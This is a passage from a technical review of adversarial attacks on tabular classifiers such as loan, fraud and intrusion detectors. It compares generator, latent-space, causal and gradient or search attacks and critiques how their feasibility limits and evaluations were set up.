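They reply that every limit needs this kind of judgement, since someone who uses a norm also has to choose ε. That is true, but a bad price list does more harm than a bad ε if readers take the resulting profits literally. They also argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists attackers with low costs will resist those with higher costs too. For attackers who seek a profit, the defender would also need an upper bound on the gain. Both bounds make the assumed attacker stronger,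 and training against a stronger attacker can reduce accuracy.

The cost of a change also differs between attackers. The longer term costs 1,667 for an applicant who intends to repay, but almost nothing for a fraudster who will disappear with the money and gain the full 12,000. A bank that tested its model with a cost of 1,667 and a budget of 1,500 would wrongly conclude that the longer term was no threat.

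Kireev and colleagues argue that a cost limit can account for inspection, which norms are meant to capture, if the calculation includes the expected loss from detection. If the bank catches 5% of forged payslips and each detection costs the applicant 4,000, a forgery costs an extra 200 on average. This works in principle, but the bank has to estimate the detection rate.

Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on the defender knowing the attacker's aims, prices, budget and gain. They test the effect of wrong guesses about the aims and the budget, but leave the effect of wrong prices to future work.

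### Must the correct class stay the same?

Most definitions of an adversarial example require the altered row to keep its original correct class. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this semantic preservation and list it among the practical requirements for attacks on tables. Without it, a changed prediction may be correct. For example, an applicant who gets a loan after taking a better-paid job hasn't deceived the model. Research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond to a model's rules, doesn't treat such applicants as adversaries.

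Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that a changed row keep its correct class. In their view, an attack is a threat if the attacker can afford a feasible row and gets what they want from it, whatever the row's correct class. They also note that people may use adversarial examples for good reasons, such as seeking redress when a classifier harms them.

Their position is convincing for fraud and bots, where the correct class depends on who produced the row. A bot that buys likes is still a bot, and a payment with a stolen card is still fraud if it's made from a different phone. The position also holds for the overdrafts in CoEvA2, since asking for more money hardly makes a customer more likely to repay.

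It is weaker for loans, because some changes affect whether the applicant will repay, which determines the correct class. A real job at 58,000 reduces the risk of default, while a forged payslip for the same amount doesn't change it. An evaluator could price the two differently and count only the forgery as an attack. Kireev and colleagues' loan prices don't separate them, because the $1,000 category covers both forged documents and permanent changes to a person's status. A success that uses this category could therefore involve either fraud or an applicant who has become more likely to repay.

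## Keeping the altered row like real data

Suppose an applicant with an income of 9,000 asks for a loan of 40,000 at 12% over 36 months. The instalment is 1,328.57 a month, or almost 16,000 a year. The application obeys every rule in the loan example, but hardly any real applicant would agree to repay far more than they earn. The bank could add a rule against this case, but someone would have to think of every other such case too. Programs that mine rules from data find only the kinds of rule they can express, and the one CaFA used could not express a rule about a sum.

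These gaps are the best argument for using a model of the data to measure plausibility. Such a model estimates how likely a row is from all its features together, so it can exclude combinations that nobody thought to forbid. Plausibility also matters because reviewers and anomaly detectors look for unusual rows. And if the model under attack fails on ordinary-looking altered rows, it may also fail on similar rows from honest applicants.

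Researchers have tried three ways to keep altered rows similar to real data. They train a network to generate the rows, search a compressed version of the data, or learn which features depend on which. The methods differ in which of the other limits they enforce directly and which they rely on their model of the data to meet.

### Networks that write altered rows

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial rows, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. As both improve, the generator's rows should increasingly resemble real data. To turn a GAN into an attack, researchers give the generator an original row and reward it for output that the target model misclassifies. After training, the generator produces each altered row in a single pass, whereas PGD and MOEVA start a new search for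 every row.

In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) designed such an attack for the NSL-KDD intrusion data. They divide the 41 features into four groups: intrinsic features such as the protocol, features of the connection's content, traffic statistics over the last two seconds, and traffic statistics over the last 100 connections. The generator cannot change the groups that are essential to the type of intrusion it is altering.

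| Intrusion | Must stay the same | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | intrinsic, two-second statistics | content, 100-connection statistics |
| Gaining access or privileges | intrinsic, content | both kinds of statistics |
| Probing | intrinsic, both kinds of statistics | content |

IDSGAN's generator receives a malicious row and nine random numbers. The attack clips the generator's output to the range from 0 to 1, rounds yes-or-no features, and keeps the essential features at their original values. This enforces mutability constraints and some structural ones. But IDSGAN treats counts as continuous, so a row can contain a fractional number of failed logins, and it doesn't check whether the changed features are consistent with each other. Its only limit on magnitude is each feature's range, and it may change every feature in the permitted groups.

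IDSGAN doesn't enforce plausibility either. The attacker can't see inside the intrusion detector, so the discriminator learns to imitate the detector's decisions instead of learning to tell real rows from generated ones, as it would in an ordinary GAN. The generator then learns to produce rows that the discriminator scores as normal. Training doesn't penalize the generator for an unrealistic row if the detector accepts it.

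Lin and colleagues tested the attack on seven kinds of detector. The share of denial-of-service rows that the detectors caught fell from 73–85% to less than 2%. For intrusions that gain access or privileges, the detectors caught at most 13% even before the attack, so those results are weak evidence about the attack. When Lin and colleagues kept another 12 features unchanged in the denial-of-service rows, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 71% of the altered rows, close to the 77% it caught without an attack. A neural network caught 48%, but naive Bayes still caught less than 1%. IDSGAN's success against some detectors therefore depended heavily on rewriting whole groups of features. These 2018 experiments altered feature tables and never produced network traffic.

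### Adapting table generators

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, criticise earlier generators for changing only independent features, which leaves out many possible attacks. They adapted four existing generators: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE. Each takes an original row x, produces an altered row x + δ, and learns to minimise

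generator's usual loss − α · L(h(x + δ), y) + β‖δ‖

The GANs are trained with a three-term loss. The first term is the usual GAN loss, which rewards rows that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The second rewards misclassification, and the third penalizes large perturbations, with the constants α and β setting the balance. Training therefore has no fixed limit on magnitude, but the evaluation rejects rows whose perturbation exceeds an ℓ2 limit, which the paper gives as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. No term limits the number of changed features.

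The usual loss doesn't ensure that the rows are feasible. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, asked five generators for ordinary synthetic rows, with no attack involved, and checked them against known rules. These are the shares of rows that broke at least one rule on four of the six datasets:

| Generator | Phishing addresses | Lending Club | Home-equity credit | Intensive care |
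|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11.1% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 98.2% |
| TableGAN | 4.9% | 6.1% | 45.6% | 96.4% |
| CTGAN | 3.1% | 11.8% | 41.6% | 99.9% |
| TVAE | 3.0% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 99.9% |
| GOGGLE | 5.9% | 13.1% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

The rates are high partly because small errors add up over many rules. The largest rule set in the study has 31 rules. If a generator satisfied each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of its rows would satisfy all 31. The rules were fairly simple. For example, one required that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level not be below the minimum. All were linear inequalities, so they didn't include the full instalment formula.

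### How the repair layer works

Stoian and colleagues' solution is a layer that repairs each row as it leaves the generator:

1. Put the features in some order.
2. Combine the rules to work out which limits each feature must obey, given only the features before it.
3. Go through the features in order and clip each one to its limits.

Suppose a generated loan application has 11 open accounts but only 8 accounts in total. If open accounts come first in the order, they stay at 11 and the total rises to 11. If the total comes first, it stays at 8 and open accounts fall to 8.

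The second step keeps the value chosen for one column from leaving no valid value for a later one. Suppose another rule limits the total to 40, and the generator outputs 45 open accounts. If the layer processes open accounts first and leaves them at 45, no total can satisfy both rules. Combining "open ≤ total" with "total ≤ 40" gives "open ≤ 40", so the layer lowers open accounts to 40 before it reaches the total.

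Stoian and colleagues prove that the repaired row always satisfies the rules if the rules are linear inequalities that don't contradict each other. The repaired row isn't always the nearest feasible row in ℓ2 distance. In the first example, the layer moves one feature by 3, while moving both to 9.5 would give a distance of only 2.1. But the layer's repair changes fewer features and keeps the account counts as whole numbers.

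The layer is differentiable, so an attacker can train a generator with it or add it after training. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried both, after extending the layer to some if–else rules. Across 48 combinations of generator, model and dataset, the success rate rose in 38 when the layer was added after training and in 37 when it was used during training. WGAN's success rate against the RLN network on the home-equity data rose from 31% to 93% with the layer added after training, but only to 46% when WGAN trained with it. Against another network on the same data, training with the layer worked better, at 95% compared with 73%. Dyrmishi and colleagues leave explaining these differences to future work. The layer made training up to 4.7 times slower but added at most 0.12 seconds to the time taken to generate the rows.

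Feasible rows can still look artificial. Stoian and colleagues trained six classifiers to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones. The classifiers' average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.87–0.95 for the original generators and 0.87–0.93 for generators trained with the layer. Adding the layer to a finished TVAE made its rows slightly easier to detect. This may be because clipping puts many rows exactly at the limit a rule allows, such as applications where every account is open.

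### Searching a compressed version of the data

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns a row into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into a row. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) changes the code instead of the row. If the VAE has learned the data well, codes close to a real row's code should decode to realistic rows.

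Their encoder gives each category a learned vector, combines these vectors with the standardised numerical features, and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 8 or 16 latent numbers. The decoder returns a value for each numerical feature and a probability for each category. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- the squared error in the reconstructed numbers
- an error for the categories, which grows as the decoder gives the original category a lower probability
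- a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that there are few gaps between them
- the loss of a small classifier that predicts the row's class from its code.

The attack is a version of Carlini–Wagner. Let z be the code of the original row, D the decoder and u the step in latent space. As before, a is the model's raw score for the correct class and b is the highest raw score among the others. The attack looks for the u that does this:

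minimise ‖u‖₂² + λ · max(0, a(D(z + u)) − b(D(z + u)))

It works as follows:

1. Encode the row, using the mean as z, and set u to zero.
2. Decode z + u and compute the sum above.
3. Move u a small step against the gradient of this sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until u barely changes, or for at most 300 iterations.
5. Decode the final code and choose the most probable option for each category.

The last step guarantees one valid option per categorical feature. The attack doesn't enforce the other rules, so the decoder can return 9.3 open accounts, an instalment that doesn't match the loan, or a different start date for the credit history. An attacker could restore immutable features afterwards, but the restored values may not fit the rest of the row. The penalty on u doesn't strictly limit magnitude either, because a short step in latent space can decode to a large perturbation.

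The row changes even when u is zero, because the VAE doesn't reproduce its input exactly. On Adult, the census dataset, the typical error in a numerical feature was about 0.18 standard deviations. In the invented loan data, an error of that size would move income by about 6,000. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 rows, the VAE reproduced 74% of the categories, so an average of about three of a row's 11 categorical features would change before the attack began. The latent attack succeeded on only 9–13% of the German Credit rows, compared with 88–95% for PGD.

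A GAN would be a poor substitute for the VAE here. When He and colleagues tried one on the Adult dataset, it reproduced only 12% of the categories, while the VAE reproduced 99%. They attribute this to the GAN's loss, which has no term that rewards accurate reconstruction.

To check whether altered rows resembled the data, He et al. measured the Mahalanobis distance between each row's latent code and the average code. Against a plain neural network on Adult, 16.5% of the latent attack's rows counted as outliers, compared with 78.2% of PGD's. The latent attack fooled the network on 51.0% of rows and PGD on 95.8%. Multiplying each success rate by the share of rows that weren't outliers gives 42.6% for the latent attack and 20.8% for PGD.

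This comparison favours the latent attack, because its search is guided by the same VAE that is used to identify outliers. The outlier cutoff is also questionable, because the paper's formula compares the distance with a statistical threshold meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent numbers, that threshold is 26.3, so the cutoff for the distance should be 5.1. If the experiments used the formula as written, they probably missed many outliers for every attack.

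### Why so many features change

He and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of changed features. They first added a penalty, with weight α, that approximates the number of features that differ between the decoded and original rows. They then tried the ℓ1 size of the difference instead. These are the results for the neural network on Adult, which has 12 features in this version:

| Penalty | Weight α | Success rate | Changed features |
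|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 4.66 |
| Approximate count | 0.01 | 51.2% | 4.65 |
| | 0.1 | 52.8% | 4.66 |
| | 0.5 | 55.4% | 4.82 |
| | 1 | 54.0% | 4.88 |
| ℓ1 size | 0.1 | 45.8% | 4.59 |
| | 0.5 | 34.8% | 4.53 |
| | 1 | 29.0% | 4.55 |

The approximate count had almost no effect, and there were slightly more changes at the two largest weights. The ℓ1 penalty reduced the total size of the changes from 4.45 to 2.55 at the largest weight, but nearly as many features changed and the success rate fell to 29%.

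The decoder is the main obstacle to changing one feature alone. Suppose a code has a single number z, and the decoder sets scaled income to 0.5z, the loan to 0.4z and open accounts to 0.2z. Any change to z then changes all three. A longer code gives the attacker more freedom, but usually not enough. The phishing data have 57 numerical features and a code of 16 numbers. To change only one feature, the attacker would have to adjust those 16 numbers so that their effects cancel out on each of the other 56 features, which is generally impossible.

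Categories are less sensitive because the decoder's probabilities can shift without changing which option is most likely. This probably explains the results in the table. Adult has four numerical features here, so an average of 4.66 changes per row is consistent with all four changing, plus less than one category on average. None of the penalties brought the average below four.

The approximate count is also a weak substitute for an actual count of changed features. For a difference d in one feature, it adds σ(20|d| − 0.1), where σ is the sigmoid function. An unchanged feature already adds 0.475, while a change of 0.3 standard deviations adds 0.997. Beyond that point the penalty is almost flat, so it does little to make the attack undo a large change.

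He and colleagues tried to remove changes from the finished row one at a time, starting from a ranking of how much each feature contributed to the misclassification. Across six datasets and three models, this reduced the number of changed features only for the neural network on the phishing dataset. They conclude that most of the changes are essential to the attack. Another explanation is that the attack stops as soon as the row is barely misclassified, because the second term in its objective is then zero. Undoing almost any useful change would return such a row to its correct class. The ℓ0 version of Carlini–Wagner avoids this problem by recalculating the other changes each time it freezes a feature.

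He and colleagues also suggest that the latent space keeps the number of changes low by itself, because it encodes related features together. The Adult results don't support this very well, since the attack seems to change every number in the row.

### Passing a change on to dependent features

A VAE learns which values occur together but not which feature determines which. In the loan table, a smaller loan leads to a smaller instalment, but an applicant can't shrink the loan by writing a smaller instalment on the form. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to learn the direction of these dependencies from the data. Their white-box attack is called the Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA).

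It starts by training ten structural causal models, each on a different random sample of the data. A structural causal model gives every feature an equation,

xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of xⱼ, noise)

where the parents are the features that directly influence xⱼ. Each fⱼ is a small neural network that predicts a number or the probabilities of the categories. Training adjusts these networks and the links between features together. It minimises the prediction error, with a penalty on the links and another that discourages loops. LCSA then keeps the strongest 10% of the links in each model. It uses ten models because a single one may mistake noise for a dependency.

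To alter a row, the attack chooses a direct change νⱼ for each feature and works through the features in order, parents first. The perturbation of feature j is

δⱼ = νⱼ + average over the models of [fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents)]

Zhou and colleagues call the second part the ripple. Suppose the loan is the only parent of the instalment, and the ensemble has just two models. One predicts that the instalment falls by 3.20 for every 100 taken off the loan, and the other predicts 3.40. The attack lowers the loan directly by 2,000 and makes no direct change to the instalment:

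| Feature | Original | Direct change | Ripple | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 12,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Instalment | 398.57 | 0 | average of −64 and −68 = −66 | 332.57 |

Carrying changes through to dependent features also gives the attack a better gradient. FENCE and CPGD can raise the loan when they should lower it, because their gradients leave out its effect on the instalment. LCSA computes the gradient with respect to the direct changes, so the gradient for the loan includes its effect through the instalment. This can also help when the model barely responds to a feature itself but responds strongly to the features that depend on it.

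### Two budgets

The perturbation has to satisfy an ordinary norm limit, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, as well as a limit on how unlikely the row becomes. LCSA scores a row by how far each feature is from its predicted value. A numerical feature adds (actual − predicted)² / 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the prediction errors in the training data. A category adds more the less probable it is. The score S is the sum over all features, averaged over the models, and the second limit is

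S(altered row) − S(original row) ≤ γ

In the example, suppose both models predicted the original instalment exactly, σ is 10 and γ is 0.5. If the loan's own contribution doesn't change, the attack can raise or lower the rippled instalment by just under 10 without exceeding γ. The ripple itself uses almost none of this margin, because the models predict it.

Zhou and colleagues set γ from the scores of the training rows, and their main experiments use the median score. Since γ limits the increase in a row's score, a row that starts at the median can end with twice that score.

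LCSA enforces this limit with an augmented Lagrangian, a penalty whose weight rises for as long as the row breaks the limit. Let v be the increase in S minus γ, so that v is positive when the row is over budget. The attack does this:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y) − λv − (ρ/2) · max(0, v)²

After each step, LCSA adds ρv to λ but keeps λ at or above zero. With ρ at 0.5, three steps with v at 0.4 would raise λ from zero to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. By default, LCSA ignores γ for the first four of 20 steps so that the search can find a promising direction. It then converts probabilities to categories and keeps only rows that fool the model and stay within γ. On the phishing data, replacing this scheme with a fixed penalty lowered the share of rows within γ from 98.5% to 71.2%.

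The norm limit can break the consistency that the ripple is meant to preserve, because the attack projects the row after computing the ripple. Suppose each feature is scaled by its range and the ℓ∞ limit is 0.05. The attack lowers the loan by 4,000, and the ripple lowers the instalment by 132. Clipping then reduces these changes to 2,000 and 75, which leaves a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 323.57. That instalment is 9 less than the models predict for a loan of that size.

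LCSA has no sparsity limit. Its only constraints are the norm limit and valid probabilities for the categories, so immutable features and exact rules need separate treatment.

### Tests with known equations

With real data, nobody knows the true causal equations. Zhou and colleagues therefore also generated four datasets from their own equations, each with four features. In the chain data, x₁ is random and the others are

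x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁ and x₄ = tanh(x₃)

plus a little noise. In the other datasets, two features influence a third, one feature influences two others, or the influences form a loop. The table shows robust accuracy and structural error, the average deviation of the altered rows from the true equations, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

| Data | CAPGD | He and colleagues' latent attack | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
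| Chain | 8.3%, error 1.59 | 14.9%, error 1.28 | 13.9%, error 0.14 |
| Two causes | 19.5%, error 2.28 | 27.1%, error 1.92 | 16.2%, error 0.11 |
| Common cause | 14.8%, error 2.01 | 20.9%, error 1.78 | 16.7%, error 0.08 |
| Loop | 18.7%, error 2.15 | 25.1%, error 1.92 | 15.3%, error 0.64 |

On the chain data, LCSA's structural error is less than a tenth of CAPGD's, though CAPGD's attacks succeed slightly more often. LCSA also has the lowest error on the other three datasets. Its error is highest on the loop dataset, which a model without loops can't represent properly. The latent attack's error is only a little below CAPGD's, so a VAE seems to capture exact dependencies poorly even with just four features. CAPGD enforces only the rules it is given, and would presumably do much better if those included the equations.

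The robust accuracies are harder to interpret, because changing these features can change the correct class. In the chain data, a row belongs to the positive class if x₃ + log(x₂ + 1) is at most 1. Without noise, a row with x₁ = 0.3 has x₂ = 0.6, x₃ = 0.75 and a sum of 1.22. Lowering x₁ to 0.2 and updating the other features to match gives x₂ = 0.4, x₃ = 0.5 and a sum of 0.84. The altered row satisfies every equation and now belongs to the positive class. If the evaluation keeps the original class, as the attack's objective does, it counts a correct prediction as an error.

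The latent attack may have the same problem with real data. Its VAE learns to separate the classes, so a step towards the other class can decode to a typical member of that class. If the attack turns a refused application into one that closely resembles those of reliable borrowers, the model may be right to accept it.

### When the causal model is wrong

It is often impossible to tell from data which of two features causes the other, since they can rise and fall together either way. Zhou and colleagues therefore damaged the learned models on purpose and ran LCSA again. On the common-cause data, the attack still worked fairly well after they removed 40% of the links, with robust accuracy at 29.5%. On the chain data, it stayed strong only when they removed no more than about 20%. Noise in the equations had little effect until it was more than three times the typical error of the learned models.

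With the links reversed instead, robust accuracy on the common-cause data stayed below 35%, but the structural error rose to 9.2, compared with 0.08 for the intact model and 2.01 for CAPGD. LCSA can therefore still fool the target model while producing rows that fit the true equations worse than those from CAPGD, which ignores causal structure. The γ limit can't prevent this, because it relies on the same faulty causal models.

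### Likely rows, valid rows and rare rows

A row can be likely under an accurate model of the data and still be infeasible. In the worked example, the ripple produced an instalment of 332.57, but the exact figure for a loan of 10,000 is 332.14. A model that allows for some noise will accept the difference, but a bank that recalculates the instalment will reject the row. On real data under an ℓ2 limit, 4.1% of LCSA's raw outputs for phishing and 51.5% for botnet traffic broke at least one written rule. An attacker can repair these rows, but then has to check both budgets again.

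Feasible rows can also be unlikely. For example, an honest applicant might be retired with a low income but want a large loan and be able to repay it from savings. A cutoff that accepts 95% of real rows would reject one honest applicant in twenty. LCSA partly avoids this problem because it compares each altered row with its original, so an unusual applicant doesn't exceed the budget before any changes. The outlier test from He and colleagues uses only the altered row's final position.

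A plausibility limit can also hide weaknesses. Models often make mistakes on unusual rows because they saw few of them in training, and an attack that avoids such rows won't find those mistakes. If the bank checks applications only against written rules, an attacker can exploit those mistakes by submitting unusual rows that follow the rules. The limit therefore makes most sense when a reviewer or an anomaly detector screens for unusual applications.

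A ripple can require the attacker to falsify more information. When the loan changes, the bank's software recalculates the instalment, so the applicant doesn't have to do anything more. But suppose the causal model has learned that education influences income. An applicant who falsely claims a doctorate doesn't start earning more, but the ripple raises the stated income too, to make the application look likely. The applicant now has to forge a payslip as well as a diploma. With a sparsity limit of k = 1, the applicant could claim only the doctorate and would have to submit the less likely row.

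## Which methods find most under equal limits

An attack may find more adversarial examples than another only because its limits were looser. A fair comparison gives every attack the same:

- trained models and rows, leaving out rows that the model already gets wrong
- magnitude limit, with the same scaling and the same treatment of one-hot columns
- feasibility rules and list of changeable features
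- amount of computation, in queries or time
- test for success, which one program applies to every attack's final output.

Small differences in these conditions can decide the result. For example, if the ℓ2 limit is 0.5 and switching a loan's purpose counts towards the limit for attack B but not for attack A, only A can change the purpose.

Computation is the hardest condition to equalise. A gradient attack takes a few computationally intensive steps, a genetic search scores thousands of rows, and a generator uses nearly all its time for training before it alters any row.

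### Gradient attacks against search

Simonetto and colleagues met most of these conditions when they introduced two attacks, CAPGD and CAA. CAPGD is an adaptive gradient attack, and CAA runs CAPGD first, then the genetic search MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. They attacked five neural networks on each of four datasets with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An altered row counted as a success only if it fooled the model, obeyed the written rules and stayed within the limit. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over the five networks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. BF* is the least-cost path search.

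| Data | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | BF* | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| Lending Club | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 50.9% | 12.9% |
| Botnet | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 73.3% | 45.2% |

MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues call "slower but more effective" than CAPGD, is more effective on average only because CAPGD never succeeds on the botnet data. Without that data, CAPGD reduces average robust accuracy further, to 33.3% compared with 35.7% for MOEVA. Across all 20 settings, CAPGD did better in 10 and MOEVA in 8, with two ties.

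The better attack also depends on the network. On the phishing data, CAPGD reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy to 10.9% and MOEVA reduced it to 18.2%. Against STG, a network that learns which features to ignore, the figures were 72.6% for CAPGD and 58.2% for MOEVA. This is why running both attacks, as CAA does, works well. CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in every setting except STG on the loan data, where BF* produced a figure 0.6 points lower.

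The run times were far from equal. CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds, MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds, and BF* took from 12 seconds to almost three hours. Extra time wouldn't have helped CAPGD much. When Simonetto and colleagues gave it 100 steps instead of ten as part of CAA, robust accuracy fell by less than four points in every setting and not at all on the botnet data. MOEVA gained more from a longer search. With ten times as many generations, the robust accuracy of VIME, a network that also learns from unlabelled rows, fell against CAA from 49.5% to 28.5% on the phishing data and from 40.8% to 0.2% on the botnet data.

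Two older gradient attacks did very badly. Over all 20 settings, LowProFool succeeded on 3 rows and CPGD on 132. CAPGD found adversarial examples for all of these and for 6,597 more. However, CPGD's settings may have held it back. Its step size starts at a tenth of ε and shrinks tenfold at intervals that depend on the total number of steps. With only ten steps, it shrinks every time, so the step sizes add up to at most

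ε × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) = ε/9

If each step is as long as its step size, the gradient steps could carry CPGD only a ninth of the permitted distance.

Even CAA misses adversarial examples. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit ε from 1.0 to 5.0, STG's robust accuracy against CAA on the loan data rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. A model's true robust accuracy can't rise when the limit is raised, because every row within a distance of 1.0 is also within 5.0. At the larger limit, CAA must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the rows, presumably because a larger region is harder to search.

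### Generators against both

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared their four adapted table generators with CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA on three networks and four datasets. Their success rate includes rows that the model misclassified from the start, so an attack achieves something only if it exceeds the model's ordinary error rate. These are averages over the three networks, with the best of WGAN's three versions for each network:

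| Data | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 6% | 80% | 67% | 75% | 56% |
| Intensive care | 20% | 51% | 46% | 50% | 18% |
| Home-equity credit | 27% | 28% | 33% | 99% | 88% |
| Faulty steel plates | 32% | 35% | 36% | 80% | 59% |

MOEVA had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 9 of the 12 settings. WGAN came second on the credit and steel data, where the gradient attacks barely worked, but last on the other two datasets. Choosing WGAN's best version after seeing the results slightly inflates its success rates.

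The other three generators were much weaker, and none of the four had a success rate above the error rate on the original intensive-care data. Against the RLN network, the basic WGAN attack succeeded 3% of the time, although the network already misclassified 19% of the original rows. The generator must have turned many of those misclassified rows into ones that broke a rule, exceeded the distance limit or were classified correctly.

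Training a generator makes sense mainly when there are many rows to alter. WGAN with the repair layer took between 2 and 25 minutes to train, but then produced altered rows in at most 0.16 seconds. Dyrmishi and colleagues give no run times for the competing attacks, so it is unclear how many rows are needed before training a generator saves time.

CPGD's results conflict with those from the CAA experiments. Against RLN on the phishing data, it had a 94% success rate in Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests, but in the earlier table it lowered robust accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.8%. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't state how many steps they ran. A longer run would avoid the shrinking steps and could explain much of the difference. If so, CAPGD's advantage over CPGD is smaller than the CAA experiments suggest.

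### LCSA's 45 out of 50

Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA, their attack that passes each change on to dependent features, against six others. They used five datasets, five networks and two norms, each with a limit of 0.5, which makes 50 settings. These are the average robust accuracies under ℓ2:

| Data | CAPGD | CaFA | Latent attack | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 34.8% | 39.7% | 47.0% | 69.5% | 10.0% |
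| Lending Club | 19.4% | 25.5% | 30.9% | 43.0% | 11.8% |
| Botnet | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Intensive care | 47.6% | 54.7% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| Malware | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Zhou and colleagues report that LCSA was the strongest attack in 45 of the 50 settings. Four of these were ties in which every attack failed, all on the botnet data with TabTransformer or STG. LCSA won the other 41 outright. It lost two settings to CAPGD, two to CaFA and one to the latent attack, which searches a compressed version of the data. Among the gradient and generative methods, CAPGD did better than the latent attack in 19 of the 25 ℓ2 settings.

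Zhou and colleagues left out CAA because they had already included its two components. CAA's published results can still be compared with theirs, because the accuracies without an attack are identical in the two papers, so the networks are probably the same. Under the same ℓ2 limit, LCSA does better in 13 of the 20 shared settings, worse in five and equally well in two. LCSA still looks like the stronger attack, but by a smaller margin.

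The limits may not have been equal either. LCSA applies the norm limit to continuous features and requires only that categorical features have valid probabilities. If the scoring follows the same rule, LCSA can switch a category without the change counting toward the limit, as attack A does in the example at the start of this section.

The results for the two norms also show that LCSA misses adversarial examples. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5 can't change any feature by more than 0.5, so every row allowed under ℓ2 is also allowed under ℓ∞. LCSA should therefore do at least as well under ℓ∞, but it did worse in 21 of 25 settings. Against VIME on the loan data, it reduced robust accuracy to 2.9% under ℓ2 but only to 15.7% under ℓ∞.

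### The conflict over MOEVA

MOEVA was much weaker in Zhou and colleagues' experiments than in Simonetto and colleagues', while CAPGD hardly changed. This table compares the robust accuracies under ℓ2 in the two papers:

| Data and network | CAPGD, 2024 / 2026 | MOEVA, 2024 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 10.9% / 11.3% | 18.2% / 54.1% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 19.3% / 20.5% | 17.5% / 67.8% |
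| Loans, TabTransformer | 27.1% / 27.9% | 10.7% / 57.2% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% / 94.9% | 40.8% / 87.6% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% / 96.0% | 0.0% / 26.1% |

In both papers, CAPGD beats MOEVA on the phishing data with TabTransformer, and MOEVA beats CAPGD on the botnet data with TabNet. The constraints can explain this difference, since the phishing data have only 14 relation constraints, which gradients can mostly handle, and the botnet data have 360. They can't explain why MOEVA did worse in the second paper, which used the same datasets and constraints as the first.

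A shorter search could explain MOEVA's weaker results in 2026. In the 2024 experiments, 50 generations of MOEVA left VIME with 76.0% robust accuracy on the botnet data and TabNet with 0.1%. MOEVA did worse than that against both networks in 2026, as if the search had stopped even earlier. Zhou and colleagues say they used the default settings from the original publication, and report that MOEVA took about 1,000 seconds, far longer than in 2024 on the same type of processor. A shorter search therefore fits the scores but not the run time, unless they attacked many more rows.

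The test for success also differed, because Zhou and colleagues additionally required an altered row to stay within γ, the likelihood limit from LCSA's own causal models. This favours LCSA, because the other attacks don't take γ into account. In a separate experiment, a gradient attack without LCSA's ripple satisfied γ on only 64.4% of phishing rows and 55.8% of loan applications. The requirement could therefore have disqualified a large share of the other attacks' otherwise successful rows.

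But the γ test doesn't seem to have weakened CAPGD. In all 20 shared settings, CAPGD's robust accuracy was within about three points of its 2024 value, which was measured without the test. The test could explain the conflict only if it rejected most of MOEVA's rows and almost none of CAPGD's. Results on the four artificial datasets with known equations suggest the opposite, since MOEVA's rows deviated less from the true equations than CAPGD's on all four.

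The cause is therefore probably how Zhou and colleagues ran MOEVA or processed its output. Putting the altered rows from both experiments through the same checker could settle the question.

It is also unclear whether outputs had to obey the written rules to count as successes in the 2026 scores. LCSA succeeded on an average of 82.3% of the loan applications that the models had classified correctly, but Zhou and colleagues report that 22.6% of the raw outputs broke at least one rule. These shares add up to more than 100%, so either a repair step corrected some outputs before scoring or some infeasible outputs counted as successes.

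### Discounting bad rows instead of rejecting them

Instead of counting every infeasible row as a failure, Silva and colleagues use a gradual discount in AURORA, an open-source tool for testing tabular models. It multiplies an attack's success rate by a factor that shrinks as the altered rows move away from the originals. The distance is Euclidean for scaled numerical features, plus the number of changed one-hot columns. The discount begins at the threshold

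T = 2C + sum of |median| over the numerical features

where C is the number of categorical features, each of which can change two columns. Let x be the distance beyond T. The factor is then

- 1 if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is between 0 and T
- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is greater than T.

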